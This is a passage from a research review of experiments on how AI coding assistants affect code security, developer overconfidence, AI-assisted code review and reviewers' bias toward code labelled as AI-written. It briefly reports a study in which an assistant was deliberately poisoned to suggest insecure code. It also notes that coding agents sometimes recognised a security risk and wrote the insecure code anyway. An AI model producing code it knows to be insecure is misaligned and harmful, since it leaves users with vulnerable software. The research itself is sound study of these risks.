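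Gemini did not clearly help people finish the programs. Participants produced 47 working programs without AI, 41 with free Gemini and 50 with paid Gemini. Two researchers checked each working program for five types of vulnerability and gave it a point for each type it avoided. The average scores were 1.81 without AI, 2.07 with free Gemini and 2.26 with paid Gemini. The table gives the share of working programs that had each vulnerability.

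| Vulnerability | No AI | Free Gemini | Paid Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure storage of passwords | 40% | 17% | 20% |
| SQL injection | 21% | 7% | 14% |
| Cross-site scripting: a browser may run text that a user typed in as code | 79% | 85% | 66% |
| Cross-site request forgery: another website can trigger actions in a logged-in user's name | 96% | 93% | 96% |
| Missing checks on what users type in | 83% | 90% | 78% |

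The overall difference between the groups was not significant (p = 0.077), nor was the difference between paid Gemini and no AI after correction for multiple comparisons (p = 0.065). Jost and colleagues correctly conclude that Gemini did not significantly improve security, but this does not prove that it had no effect. Their model estimates that the chance of avoiding a given vulnerability rose from 36% to 46% with the paid version. They chose the sample size to detect a medium-sized effect, so the study could easily have missed a smaller one.

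The gain was mostly in password storage. A standard test comparing participants who had Gemini with those who did not gives a p-value of about 0.01 for that vulnerability. That would be good evidence from a single comparison, but it is weaker here because this was the most striking of five. Developers generally know to scramble passwords before storing them and can ask for help with it. Almost every program was vulnerable to request forgery, and only four participants reported doing anything about it.

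The team measured experience but did not assign people to groups by it. More experienced programmers tended to score higher. About five more years of experience was associated with 23% higher odds of avoiding a vulnerability according to the paper's table of results, although its text also gives 43%. The simple correlation between experience and score was 0.2, so experience accounted for about 4% of the variation in scores. People who reported a background in security scored no higher than those without one (1.95 against 2.20).

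Participants without a security background scored an average of 1.80 without AI and 2.68 with paid Gemini. Those with a security background averaged 1.81 and 2.00. This could mean that Gemini helps people who know less about security, but two of the four averages come from about 20 people each. The team's statistical model also had no term for whether Gemini helped some people more than others. The team's conclusion that Gemini cannot fully replace programming experience is reasonable, but they did not test it directly.

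Participants trusted the free and paid versions of Gemini about equally to write secure code, with average ratings of 4.20 and 4.06 on a scale from 1 to 7. Two participants, however, treated the price as a sign of quality, and one of them reasoned that a paid version "must generate good code, right?"

### Is the overconfidence already there?

Assisted participants at Stanford were more confident than the control group, but the two 2026 experiments suggest that most of their overconfidence would have existed without the assistant.

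After each task, Mousavi and colleagues asked participants whether they believed they had solved it securely.

| Task | Condition | Disagreed | Neutral | Agreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connection | With Copilot | 1 | 7 | 14 |
| Connection | Without Copilot | 3 | 2 | 17 |
| OAuth | With Copilot | 2 | 3 | 17 |
| OAuth | Without Copilot | 5 | 3 | 14 |

Across the two tasks, 31 of 44 answers expressed confidence among participants using Copilot, the same number as among those working without it. Copilot users were more confident than the others on the harder task and less confident on the easier one. Copilot may have reduced outright doubt, since only three of its users recognised that their code was insecure, compared with eight of those working without it. The team found no significant effect of Copilot on these ratings.

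In the Gemini study, freelancers without AI rated the security of their work at 5.23 out of 7, although their programs avoided fewer than two of the five vulnerabilities on average. The ratings were slightly higher with free Gemini (5.41) and paid Gemini (5.48), and the programs also scored slightly better. In the study by Asare and colleagues, participants without Copilot were less confident on the harder problem, and their programs were slightly worse. Neither study clearly shows that confidence differed more than the security of the code.

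An assistant may therefore make developers a little more confident that their code is secure, but developers without one already overestimate its security by a wide margin. Only Perry and colleagues have evidence that an assistant also weakens the link between confidence and actual security, and their evidence comes from very small groups.

Some of the apparent overconfidence may also come from different standards, since the researchers judged programs against a checklist that participants had not seen. A freelancer who calls a two-hour exercise secure may mean that it is good enough for an exercise. Confidence ratings cannot show whether a participant meant this or missed the vulnerability.

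### Why the results differ

The table sets the five experiments side by side.

| Experiment | Participants | Model | Task | Working code | Security | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perry and colleagues | 47, mostly students | Codex (davinci-002) | Five short tasks in Python, JavaScript and C | Not the main outcome | Odds of a secure answer about halved (p = 0.056) | Higher with the assistant on all five tasks |
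| Sandoval and colleagues | 58 students | Codex (cushman-001) | Linked list in C | Slightly better, not significant | Fewer severe bugs per line, slightly more per function | Not reported |
| Asare and colleagues | 25, mostly graduate students | Copilot, based on Codex | Two C problems | 20 working programs with, 18 without | No significant difference | Higher with Copilot on the harder problem |
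| Mousavi and colleagues | 44 professionals | Copilot on GPT-4o | Two Java tasks | Doubled on the harder task | No fully secure program in either condition | 31 of 44 confident in both conditions |
| Jost and colleagues | 159 freelancers | Gemini, free and paid | Web application in Python | 41 (free) and 50 (paid), against 47 | Scores slightly higher, not significant | Slightly higher with Gemini |

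Chance explains part of the disagreement. The estimates from the two C experiments are too imprecise to rule out either a moderate harm or a moderate benefit. The odds ratios from Perry and colleagues and Jost and colleagues are further apart, by roughly two and a half standard errors, but they are not quite comparable because one team asked whether a whole answer was secure and the other counted vulnerabilities one at a time. Egli and Balebako (2026) argue in *How to Compare the Security of Code Written by Humans* that differences in tasks, instructions and measures produce much of the inconsistency in this research.

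Task difficulty poorly explains the remaining differences. Asare and colleagues saw a small security gain on their harder problem, but Mousavi and colleagues saw none on theirs, even though the assistant helped most with getting the code to work there. Difficulty seems to predict how much an assistant helps people finish.

The programming language does not explain the differing results either. Two experiments in C found little effect, and the C task was the only one at Stanford where the estimate favoured the assistant, so assistants may do relatively little harm in C. But in Python, assistant users wrote less secure code at Stanford, while the Gemini users wrote slightly more secure code.

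The results do not follow participants' level of experience either. Students took part in both the most unfavourable experiment and one that found no harm, and professionals who knew that security counted still produced no fully secure program. Expertise may also have less effect than expected on how people use an assistant. *Factors Influencing the Quality of AI-Generated Code* lists developer expertise as a key influence, but in *Exploring the Role of Security Experience and ChatGPT Usage Strategies* (2026), participants with more and less security expertise used ChatGPT in broadly similar ways. About nine in ten of each group asked it to write a specific protection, though the more expert group more often asked it to check whether their code was secure.

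The instructions given to participants cannot explain the disagreement either. Four of the five teams told participants that security mattered, and their results range from harm to a possible benefit. The fifth team, Sandoval and colleagues, presented their study as one about writing code with a model and found no harm.

Newer models are a more plausible explanation for the differing results. The Stanford assistant tended to suggest weak encryption, whereas people with Gemini stored passwords more safely than people without it. Worse suggestions also appear to produce worse code. In *Poisoned ChatGPT Finds Work for Idle Hands*, Oh and colleagues (2023) gave some of 30 professional developers an assistant deliberately corrupted to suggest insecure code, and its users were more likely to write insecure programs. Yet model age cannot fully explain the results, because Sandoval and colleagues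 found no harm with a Codex model from the same period as the Stanford one. Every change of model also came with new tasks and participants, so no experiment isolates the model's effect.

The type of vulnerability may matter more than any of these, since results vary widely within single experiments. Gemini users did better on password storage but no better on request forgery. Students with Codex had more bugs in functions that read or write data, and fewer in those that rearrange the list. Assistants seem to help when the usual solution already includes the protection or the developer knows to ask for it, but they help little when the program runs equally well without it. An overall verdict on whether assistants make code less secure therefore depends heavily on which vulnerabilities the researchers chose.

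### Coding agents and newer models

No controlled experiment appears to have measured the security of code that people produce with a coding agent, or with any model released in 2026. The available evidence comes from tests without human participants. *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (2025) reports exploitable vulnerabilities in more than 70% of the agent-written code that worked correctly. In *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* (2026), agents sometimes identified a risk and wrote the insecure code anyway. They produced substantially fewer vulnerabilities when asked for a production-ready program or given an add-on with security instructions. Detailed technical requests could backfire, because the agents followed insecure specifications literally.

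These tests can show which requests lead to safer code, but not whether people make them. *The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings* (2026), which compares security-focused with neutral prompts across 400 generated applications, assumes that the model's default code ships unless the person asks for security. The experiments with people suggest that they seldom ask. Only two of the 44 professionals did so deliberately, and none of the 14 engineers observed for *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026) mentioned security in their first prompts. A security prompt that works well in a benchmark may therefore protect few users unless the tool adds it automatically.

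In all five experiments, people handled the code themselves, and many edited it, but someone who asks an agent for a whole application may read very little of its code. If nobody reads the code and no automatic check catches the fault, that person accepts every insecure function that appears to work, even if they would have been cautious with a single suggestion.

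## Experiments that give reviewers an AI-written review

A reviewer who starts from an AI-written review may endorse a mistaken comment. They may also stop looking once they have dealt with the AI's comments, and so miss whatever the AI missed. Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024) compared developers' reviews of small programs with and without an AI-written review in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*. Their study is still the main controlled experiment on the question.

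### How the experiment worked

The 29 participants had programmed for 11.4 years on average. All but one, a graduate student with industry experience, were professional developers. They reviewed six small programs, including a maze generator, a stopwatch and a number converter. Each program had a Java and a Python version, between 75 and 528 lines long.

The team seeded 48 issues across the twelve versions, with one to seven in each. Going by the paper's percentages, about 14 of them affected what a program did. In the number converter, for example, the code for hexadecimal (base 16) used base 8, so the number 26 came out as 32 instead of 1A. The other issues, such as duplicated code or documentation that no longer matched the program, made the code harder to maintain. The team chose this mix because earlier research had found that about three quarters of the issues reviewers raise are about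 maintainability.

The team asked each developer for three reviews, each of a different program and under a different condition:

- **No AI review.** The developer started from scratch.
- **GPT-4 review.** The team asked GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, for a detailed review and attached its comments to the code in the editor. Developers could keep, edit or delete these comments and add their own.
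- **Complete review.** The researchers wrote comments on all the seeded issues in the program and no others, had ChatGPT reword them, and told developers that a tool had generated them. This simulated a future tool that finds every important issue.

Because not everyone finished all three, the team selected 72 reviews, 24 per condition, so that each program appeared equally often in every condition.

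| Average per review, unless stated | No AI review | GPT-4 review | Complete review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issues in the supplied review | none | 8.8 | 4.0 |
| Supplied issues that the developer kept | none | 7.1 | 4.0 |
| Issues in the final review | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Issues the developer added (by subtraction) | 7.7 | 4.7 | 5.6 |
| Seeded issues in the final review (median) | 50% | 50% | usually 100% |
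| Different lines commented on, all 24 reviews together | 484 | 371 | 407 |
| Minutes spent | 42 | 56 | 57 |
| Confidence, from 1 to 5 | 3.5 | 3.7 | 3.8 |

### What reviewers kept

Tufano and colleagues report that reviewers kept 89% of GPT-4's issues on average, although they kept an average of 7.1 out of 8.8 issues per review, which is 81%. The 89% is probably the average of each review's percentage, which gives short and long reviews equal weight, while the 81% gives every issue equal weight. For example, if one reviewer keeps both issues of a two-issue review and another keeps 9 of 14, the average of their percentages is 82%, but together they kept 11 of 16 issues, or 69%. GPT-4's reviews contained between 0 and 14 issues, and the gap suggests that reviewers discarded a larger share of the issues in the longer ones.

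Neither figure is an overreliance rate, because the team did not establish which of GPT-4's comments were wrong. Instead, two developers from outside the study rated the severity of the issues from 1 (no need to fix before approval) to 3 (must fix). The seeded issues averaged 2.2, the other issues that unaided reviewers had found averaged 1.8, and GPT-4's other issues averaged 1.6. One comment that both raters scored 1 praised a method and suggested adding explanatory notes to it, though the code was already fairly clear.

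The raters agreed only moderately (0.315, where 1 is perfect agreement), and their average rating of 2.2 is not far above the middle of the rating scale. Tufano and colleagues write that the AI review did not help people find more "high-severity" issues, by which they mean the seeded issues, most of which were maintenance problems.

A trivial comment does little harm to the code, but whoever wrote the change has to read it. Final reviews averaged 27.8 sentences with the GPT-4 review and 16.3 without it, though the number of lines they commented on did not differ significantly. In the survey for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), about half of developers reported that AI comments were too long or complex at least half the time, and a similar share reported that the comments missed important issues that often.

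### Did the AI review narrow reviewers' attention?

Tufano and colleagues conclude that reviewers concentrated on the places the AI review pointed to and neglected the rest of the code. Their most striking evidence is the share of seeded issues found. GPT-4's reviews already contained 42% of these issues on average, yet the developers who started from them finished with a median of 50%, the same as developers who started with nothing. If they had searched for the remaining 58% as successfully as unaided reviewers search a whole program, they would have done much better:

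expected share = 0.42 + 0.58 × 0.50 = 0.71

A result of 50% implies that reviewers found only about 14% of the issues GPT-4 had missed (0.08 ÷ 0.58). This figure is rough because it mixes a mean with a median and assumes they kept all of GPT-4's correct comments.

Distraction is one explanation. Another is that GPT-4 found the easy issues and missed the hard ones. If unaided reviewers mostly find those same easy issues and a few more, they will also end up at 50%, and a GPT-4 review would change little even if reviewers searched exactly as before. Separating these explanations would require checking how often unaided reviewers found the issues that GPT-4 missed. The paper does not make this comparison, although the team has published its data.

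The statistical model cannot settle the matter. It estimates how the GPT-4 review changed the odds of finding a seeded issue, taking account of the program, the type of issue and the reviewer's experience. The coefficient was −0.004, with a standard error of 0.351:

odds ratio = e^(−0.004) ≈ 1.00

95% interval = e^(−0.004 ± 1.96 × 0.351) ≈ 0.50 to 1.98

For a reviewer who would find half of the issues alone, that interval runs from 33% to 66%, so the GPT-4 review could have done considerable harm or helped a good deal. The true uncertainty is probably larger because, as in the Stanford regression, the data include repeated results from the same person. The 71% is slightly above the upper limit, so reviewers probably found fewer issues than they would have by adding GPT-4's finds to a full, independent search of their own, though the interval doesn't show why.

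#### Issues that reviewers added themselves

Reviewers added 4.7 issues of their own to the GPT-4 review, compared with 7.7 when they worked alone. Overlap could explain the difference, since nobody needs to write a comment that is already there. If reviewers would have raised three of GPT-4's 7.1 issues anyway, that would account for the total of 11.8 issues (7.7 + 7.1 − 3.0) without any loss of attention.

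For that to be the whole explanation, GPT-4 would have to raise 39% of the issues a reviewer would raise (3.0 ÷ 7.7). *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* (2026) had ChatGPT review 179 pull requests from real projects that people had already reviewed, and it raised only 10% of the quality issues in the human comments. At that rate the overlap would be under one issue, which would leave about two missing issues unexplained. But the overlap is probably larger for a short, self-contained program, because reviewers in real projects draw on knowledge that a model lacks.

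The complete-review condition is a cleaner test because its comments covered only the seeded issues. Unaided reviewers reported 7.7 issues, about two of them seeded (half of an average of four), which leaves roughly 5.7 others. Developers who started from the complete review added almost as many, 5.6. This suggests that four correct comments did not stop reviewers from looking further. Nine comments might have had more effect, and each average covers only 24 reviews.

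#### Lines that reviewers commented on

The 24 reviews that started from GPT-4's comments covered 371 different lines between them, 23% fewer than the 484 covered by the unaided reviews. This difference measures the variety among reviewers, though people often read it as a sign that each reviewer looked at less code. Two people who start from the same list already share its lines before reading any code. In the Java number converter, three unaided reviewers raised eight issues on lines that neither of the other two had commented on, while three reviewers with the GPT-4 review raised three such issues.

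Individual reviews showed no narrowing. After adjustment for program and experience, a review that started from GPT-4's comments covered about 5 more lines than an unaided one, with a 95% interval from 18 fewer to 28 more. Comments are also an imperfect record of attention, since a reviewer can study a passage closely without commenting on it.

The loss of variety could still matter. Projects sometimes ask two people to review a change because each notices different things. If both start from the same AI review, the second reviewer may add less, even if both work as hard as before. The team reports no significance test for the difference in distinct lines.

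#### A direct test with human comments

An older experiment measured distraction more directly, though with comments that appeared to come from a person. In *Primers or Reminders?*, Spadini, Çalikli and Bacchelli (2020) had 85 developers each review one of two Java code changes. Each change contained three bugs, two of one type and one of another. Some participants, chosen at random, saw a comment from an earlier reviewer that pointed out one of the two matching bugs. The researchers counted how many participants found the other matching bug and how many found the unrelated one.

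In one change, the two bugs were missing checks for null (absent) values in a function's inputs. Reviewers normally overlook these because they expect the calling code to check them. Of the 21 people who saw the comment pointing out one missing check, 13 found the other, compared with 2 of the 17 who did not see the comment. The comment reminded them to look for this kind of bug.

But reviewers who saw the comment found the unrelated bug less often (14 of 21, or 67%) than those who did not (14 of 17, or 82%). The difference is not significant (p = 0.275), and Spadini and colleagues conclude that existing comments remind reviewers without distracting them. The evidence that comments remind reviewers is strong, but the odds ratio for the unrelated bug was 0.43, with an interval from 0.09 to 2.00. With only 38 people reviewing this change, the experiment could not rule out a large distraction.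 In the other change, the comment concerned a type of bug that reviewers usually look for, and it made no detectable difference to whether they found either bug.

The two experiments make it plausible that an AI-written review shifts some of reviewers' attention, but they do not establish that reviewers miss serious bugs as a result. The content of the comments probably matters too. A comment about an unusual kind of bug can prompt a reviewer to look for others like it, whereas a list of comments on documentation gives little reason to test whether the hexadecimal conversion works.

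### What the complete review shows about trust

Reviewers kept nearly all the comments in the complete review, even though they believed a tool had written them, so there was almost no underreliance in this condition.

The experiment cannot reveal overreliance, because every comment in the AI review was correct. A reviewer who accepted every comment unread would have submitted the same list as one who checked each carefully. The review also included all the seeded issues, so reviewers could not be misled by omissions. A proper test would include false comments or leave out some serious bugs, and count how often reviewers noticed.

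The time measurements suggest that reviewers did at least some checking. They spent an average of 57 minutes when given the complete review, including 17 reading and writing comments, and 42 minutes when given none, including 12 on comments. Tufano and colleagues attribute the extra time to reading, understanding and double-checking the supplied comments. The differences were not significant, and the team discarded 13 of the 72 measurements as errors. The data therefore do not prove that AI reviews slow people down, but they show no sign of the time savings often given as a reason to use them.

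Reviewers' confidence hardly changed. The GPT-4 review raised it by 0.10 points and the complete review by 0.18 after adjustment, both with a standard error of about 0.21. In the Stanford experiment, by contrast, people with an assistant were more confident on every task. Tufano and colleagues suggest one possible reason, which is that a list of problems does not help a reviewer understand the program. A review full of criticisms may also be less reassuring than code that runs.

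Reviewers who submitted all the seeded issues were barely more confident than those who had found half, which isn't surprising because they had no way of knowing their list was complete. The team did not report whether more confident reviewers found more issues, which would have shown how well calibrated their confidence was.

### The advice to review manually first

Tufano and colleagues recommend that reviewers read the code themselves and consult an automated review only afterwards, as a further check. The reviewer's own search is then finished before the AI can influence it. How much the AI adds depends on how far its finds overlap with the reviewer's. With the experiment's figures of 50% for an unaided reviewer and 42% for GPT-4, the combined share of seeded issues would be:

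- 50% if the reviewer had already found everything that GPT-4 found;
- 71% if the two found issues independently of each other;
- 92% if they never found the same issue.

The advice to review manually first is sensible but remains untested, because reviewers in all three conditions either saw the AI's comments from the start or never saw them. *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025) compared AI reviews shown up front with reviews available on demand, but measured which version developers preferred. Reviewers who have just finished a manual review may be reluctant to reopen it, and may dismiss a correct comment that contradicts their conclusions. Tufano and colleagues acknowledge that reviewing manually first saves no time, which would make it hard to sustain in a team that adopted AI review to keep up with a growing number of changes.

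### Stronger models and accept-or-reject decisions

No published experiment appears to have repeated the comparison with a newer model. *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* leaves controlled experiments on cooperation between human and automated reviewers to future work. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) still cites the 2024 experiment when warning against trusting AI reviews too much.

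A stronger model could change the result even if people behaved in the same way. The share of issues in the final review is roughly

share found = a + (1 − a) × h

where a is the share that the AI finds and h is the share of the remaining issues that the reviewer finds. In the 2024 experiment a was 0.42 and h about 0.14, which gives 0.50, no better than an unaided reviewer. If a rose to 0.72, about the rate at which the best agent tested by Yang and colleagues caught known bugs in public projects, a reviewer who added nothing at all would still finish well above 50%. The two sets of bugs are not comparable, so this is only an illustration. But it shows that an AI review can reduce people's own effort and still improve the outcome, just as total overreliance on a good assistant can beat working alone.

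The benefit would be smallest where the AI is weakest. Yang and colleagues found that review agents were less effective on larger changes and on bugs that a reader can recognise only by understanding other parts of the code. In those cases, a human search is most useful and relying on the AI's list does the most harm.

The 2024 experiment also did not measure whether participants would approve or reject the code. They only wrote comments, so it is unclear whether reviewers who found fewer serious issues would have approved a faulty program. One serious issue is enough to reject a change, so missing a second may not change the decision.

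In *The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions*, Singh, Sovrano and colleagues (2026) asked 385 participants to review a code change that included a proposed revision, a small edit that responds to a review comment and can be accepted with one action. Some revisions were correct and some were not. The team varied how complex the code was and whether a label attributed the revision to a person or an AI. Participants accepted incorrect revisions significantly more often when the code was complex. The label had no statistically supported effect.

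This comes closer to measuring overreliance than anything in the 2024 experiment, since the researchers knew which revisions were wrong and recorded who accepted them. However, it concerns a single edit, not the approval of a whole pull request. Every participant also saw a proposed revision, so there was no unaided group to show whether the suggestions made the final code worse. Complexity seems to affect both people and review agents. People accepted more wrong revisions in complex code, and Yang and colleagues found that review agents caught fewer bugs in large and varied changes.

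## How reviewers judge code labelled as AI-written

Singh and colleagues found no clear evidence that an AI label affected whether people accepted a revision. That part of their experiment tested the effect of reviewers' beliefs about authorship, separately from the quality of AI-written code. Other researchers have run similar tests with small pull requests and longer passages of code, and some recorded where reviewers looked.

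### Same code, different label

Suppose a project merges 80% of the pull requests that people write and 65% of those that an AI writes. Its reviewers may distrust AI, or the AI's changes may be worse, larger or less useful. To separate these causes, researchers show different reviewers the same code and change only whether it is labelled as written by a person or by an AI. If the AI label lowers acceptance by 2 percentage points, distrust explains about 2 points of the 15-point gap and other causes explain the rest.

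Researchers label the same code as AI-written for some reviewers and as a person's work for others, because a reviewer who saw it under both labels would realise that one was false. They usually hide the purpose of the study too, because reviewers who knew it might try to appear fair.

A reviewer who rejects more code when it is labelled as AI-written may be catching more faults or rejecting more good code. Most label experiments do not record which faults each reviewer found, so their results are better evidence of reviewers' attitudes than of overreliance.

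### Bias against machines before language models

The earliest of these experiments concerned automated program repair, in which a tool generates fixes for bugs. In *Biases and Differences in Code Review using Medical Imaging and Eye-Tracking* (Huang, Leach and colleagues, 2020), 37 computer science students accepted or rejected 60 small pull requests while lying in a brain scanner. They saw a picture of the supposed author (a man, a woman or a computer) for five seconds, then the code for 25 seconds. They accepted 78.0% of the pull requests attributed to a computer, 79.7% of those attributed to a man and 84.4% of those attributed to a woman.

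The overall difference is significant (p < 0.05), but most of it comes from the higher acceptance of code attributed to women. The machine and man labels are only 1.7 points apart, and a standard test on those two groups alone gives p ≈ 0.5. Each pull request also carried only two of the three labels, so the groups did not contain exactly the same code. There is therefore only weak evidence that the students held machine-labelled code to a higher standard, although they admitted to a bias against machines when asked afterwards. *Automatic Bias Detection in Source Code Review* (Alebachew and Brown, 2024) reports that participants justified this bias by calling the machine-labelled code too complex and harder to understand, even though people had written it.

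In *Trustworthiness Perceptions in Code Review*, Bertram, Hong and colleagues (2020) asked ten students to review six fixes to a Java charting program, half attributed to a repair tool and half to a person. Acceptance rates and review times did not differ significantly between the two groups of fixes. The students rated the fixes attributed to a person as more readable, but they rated those attributed to the tool higher overall and were more willing to give the tool a critical task. They looked more at the code when they were told a person had written the fix, and more at the tests when they were told the tool had. If that pattern holds more widely, reviewers of machine-written code may depend heavily on the quality of its tests.

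### Eye tracking with an AI label

Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test in *Same Scrutiny, More Time* with 32 practitioners from 20 organisations, who averaged seven years of industry experience. Each person reviewed four Python files of about 77 lines, with up to ten minutes per file. The team adapted the files from two popular open-source projects, using versions from before October 2021 so that no language model had written any of the code. They then added faults and examples of poor style.

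In two of the four files, comments attributed passages to a fictional tool called CodeForgeAI. Each comment included the date and the prompt, and the editor highlighted the passage. The four files contained seven such passages, from 2 to 25 lines long, and the team rotated the labels so that some people saw each passage with a label and others saw it without one.

The eye tracker recorded fixations, in which the eye rests on one point for more than 200 milliseconds, and saccades, the jumps between them. Total fixation time indicates how long someone spends taking in a passage. Short saccades suggest close, line-by-line reading, and long ones suggest skimming.

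Reviewers fixated on a passage for about 39% longer when it was labelled as AI-written (95% interval 9% to 75%; the estimate on a logarithmic scale was 0.33, with an interval from 0.09 to 0.56). They spent about 5 seconds longer on a six-line passage that otherwise took 15 seconds, and about 15 seconds (60%) longer on a complex 25-line one. The label made little difference for very short passages. Saccade length did not change (estimate 0.01, interval −0.07 to 0.10).

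Khojah and colleagues conclude that reviewers spent more time on the labelled code but did not read it more thoroughly, even though many said they had. That conclusion depends on using saccade length to measure thoroughness. Reviewers who read at the same pace but went back over difficult lines would add fixation time without shortening their saccades. The paper cites earlier research in which people who fixated longer on faulty code found more bugs. The team told participants that it would not assess their performance and did not count the faults they found, so it is unclear whether the extra time helped.

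The cause of the extra time is also uncertain, because the label included highlighting and the prompt as well as the author's identity. Highlighting draws the eye, and fourteen participants reported using the prompt, either as a requirement that the code had to meet or as an explanation of what the code did. Some of the extra time may therefore come from reviewers using this information rather than from distrust. Repeating the experiment with highlighting and a human author's note on the unlabelled passages could separate these explanations.

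#### What reviewers looked for

In interviews afterwards, 20 of the 32 participants said they had judged all the code by the same criteria. The other 12 said they had changed what they looked for depending on how much they trusted AI. Those who trusted it more expected the logic to be right and concentrated on readability, conventions and consistency with the rest of the code. One test manager trusted the logic of AI-written code more than that of human-written code, but expected AI-written code to have more quality problems. Those who trusted AI less concentrated on whether the code did the right thing, and one developer worried that logical errors in AI-written code would pass the tests.

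This suggests that overreliance could arise without any drop in reviewing time. The test manager spent longer on the files with AI labels than on the others, but looked mainly for poor style. Such a reviewer could spend a long time on a passage and still accept a logical fault. However, the evidence comes from interviews, and the eye-tracking data showed no consistent difference between the people who changed their criteria and those who did not.

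The label also affected how people interpreted odd code. A game developer said that strangely complex code probably had a reason behind it if a person wrote it, but looked suspicious if it came from an AI. Reviewers may be right to give a colleague the benefit of the doubt, since the colleague can explain the choice if asked.

### AI disclosure and seniority at Microsoft

*Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases Code Review* (Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger experiment, which tested labels for both AI use and the author's job level. Between October and November 2025, 447 Microsoft software engineers each reviewed the same four code changes, for a total of 1,788 reviews. Each change came from a fictional author who was either a Level 1 engineer, the most junior grade, or a Principal engineer. The accompanying message stated either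 that AI had assisted with the code or that the author had used no AI. Every participant saw all four combinations of job level and AI use, randomly assigned to the four changes.

Three of the changes came from earlier experiments by Spadini and colleagues, including two from their study of existing review comments. One of these had four seeded bugs and the other two had two each. The fourth change, a tic-tac-toe program, was AI-generated and had no seeded bugs. After each review, participants rated the code's quality, readability and security, and the author's competence and diligence. The team combined the ratings into scores measured in standard deviations, a unit based on how widely the ratings vary.

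Disclosing AI use had no detectable effect on the author's competence score, the ratings of the code or the number of comments. The competence score was 0.034 standard deviations lower with disclosure, with a 95% interval from a drop of 0.130 to a rise of 0.061 (p = 0.48). The same code scored 0.148 higher when its supposed author was a Principal engineer (p = 0.001), and the author's competence score was 0.178 higher (p < 0.001). The effect of seniority did not depend on whether the author had used AI.

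The seniority result confirms that the experiment could detect an effect of a label on identical code. But the two labels were not equally prominent. The code author's title stayed at the top of the page next to a name and picture, while the AI disclosure was one sentence in the message. Participants who wrote optional feedback mentioned AI in 28 of 238 reviews with the disclosure and 7 of 236 without it, so some of them had noticed it, but Butler and colleagues did not ask everyone whether they had.

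Butler and colleagues summarise an experiment by Gai, Hou and Tu (2025) at a large Chinese technology company, in which reviewers rated engineers who used AI as less competent. The drop equals about 0.28 on the Microsoft scale. The Microsoft interval excludes an average drop larger than 0.130, but if only some reviewers noticed the disclosure, the average understates its effect on them. If fewer than about 46% noticed (0.130 ÷ 0.28), a drop of 0.28 among those who did would still fit the data.

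The experiment also provides little evidence about overreliance, despite the seeded bugs. The team counted comments but does not report which bugs reviewers found, and participants did not accept or reject the changes. Some left no comments even on code with seeded bugs, so partway through the study the team began requiring at least one. Two reviewers can give the same rating and leave the same number of comments even if only one noticed a serious fault.

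### Do AI faults look more plausible?

Even if reviewers judge AI-written code fairly, its faults may be harder to see. In *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard*, software engineering researcher Diomidis Spinellis (2026) attributes this to differences in how people and models make mistakes. A programmer may forget a step, misapply a rule or misread the specification, and a reviewer who thinks differently has a good chance of noticing. A language model produces likely continuations of text, so its code tends to look right even when it is wrong.

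He adds that writing code by hand forces programmers to understand the system, because they can't get far otherwise. Reviewing an AI's change that has already passed the automatic tests doesn't force this, so a reviewer can approve the change while wrongly believing they understand it. People often misjudge their own understanding. In the psychological research he cites, students overestimated how well they could explain devices such as sewing machines and can openers.

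A senior engineer quoted in *On AI Coding and Its Discontents* said that features he generated with a coding agent crashed his company's product twice, and warned that such code looks reasonable but can hide bugs. In *The Perfection Paradox* (2026), only 3 of 16 experts correctly identified the AI-written interface specification among those they saw. Several who took it for human work cited its consistency or its coverage of edge cases as signs of an experienced designer. This supports the idea that AI output can look expert, but the experts were judging specifications, not looking for faults in code.

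A label experiment cannot test the argument because the code stays the same. The hypothetical figures below show the share of faults that reviewers might find.

| Who made the fault | Presented as a person's work | Presented as AI work |
|---|---|---|
| A person | 60% | 60% |
| A model | 40% | 40% |

An experiment that changes only the label compares results for the same kind of code under two labels, and finds no difference. The claim about plausible faults concerns the difference between AI-written and human-written code. Khojah and colleagues inserted faults into human-written code, and the one AI-generated change in the Microsoft experiment had no seeded bugs.

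Tang and colleagues (2024) had 28 students check and repair code that Copilot had written, and told only some of them where it came from. According to Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Plausible Is Not Enough*, telling students the source increased some forms of checking and improved performance. This is the most direct evidence here that knowing code is AI-written can help people deal with real model faults. But no group repaired human faults, so the experiment does not show whether AI or human faults are harder to find.

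A proper comparison would take real faults that people and models made on the same tasks, keep only those that passed the same automatic tests, and hide who wrote the code. Researchers should not match the faults on how hard they are to notice, since that would remove the difference they want to measure.

Human faults can be just as hard to spot. For example, Mousavi and colleagues' participants all left out the server-name check, whether or not they used Copilot, and a reviewer could notice the gap only by knowing that the check should be there. Spinellis's argument is plausible for faults hidden by fluent code, but it probably matters less for omissions like this.

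### Strict, lenient or neutral?

The experiments suggest that reviewers are now close to neutral in their decisions and ratings, though they may spend longer on code they believe an AI wrote. The main sign of leniency is that the ten students in Bertram and colleagues' study gave higher overall ratings to fixes labelled as machine-written. Reviewers' self-reports are less neutral. In a survey of 239 practitioners by Rahman and colleagues, 64.9% said they initially trusted AI-written pull requests less than human-written ones.

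Reviewers may have become less strict about code labelled as AI-written as they got used to AI. Gai, Hou and Tu found a penalty of 0.46 standard deviations among reviewers who had not adopted AI and only 0.02 among those who had. At Microsoft, where the average penalty was negligible, 97.8% of participants used AI to generate code. However, people who already thought well of AI were probably more likely to adopt it, so using it may not have changed their attitude.

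The label's meaning has also changed. In 2020 it meant that a tool had produced a fix by itself, whereas at Microsoft it meant that a colleague had used AI and remained responsible for the result. The Microsoft finding may therefore not apply to pull requests that a coding agent writes and submits with little human involvement.

Reviewing AI-written code in the same way as human-written code can let more faults through. Suppose reviewers find 60% of the faults in both. If 100 human-written changes contain 10 faults and 100 AI-written changes contain 20, reviewers will miss 4 faults in the human-written changes and 8 in the AI-written ones. To miss only 4 in the AI-written changes, they would need to find 80% of the faults. Spending more time on those changes would help only if reviewers found more faults as a result.

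## Experiments on explanations, highlighting and timing

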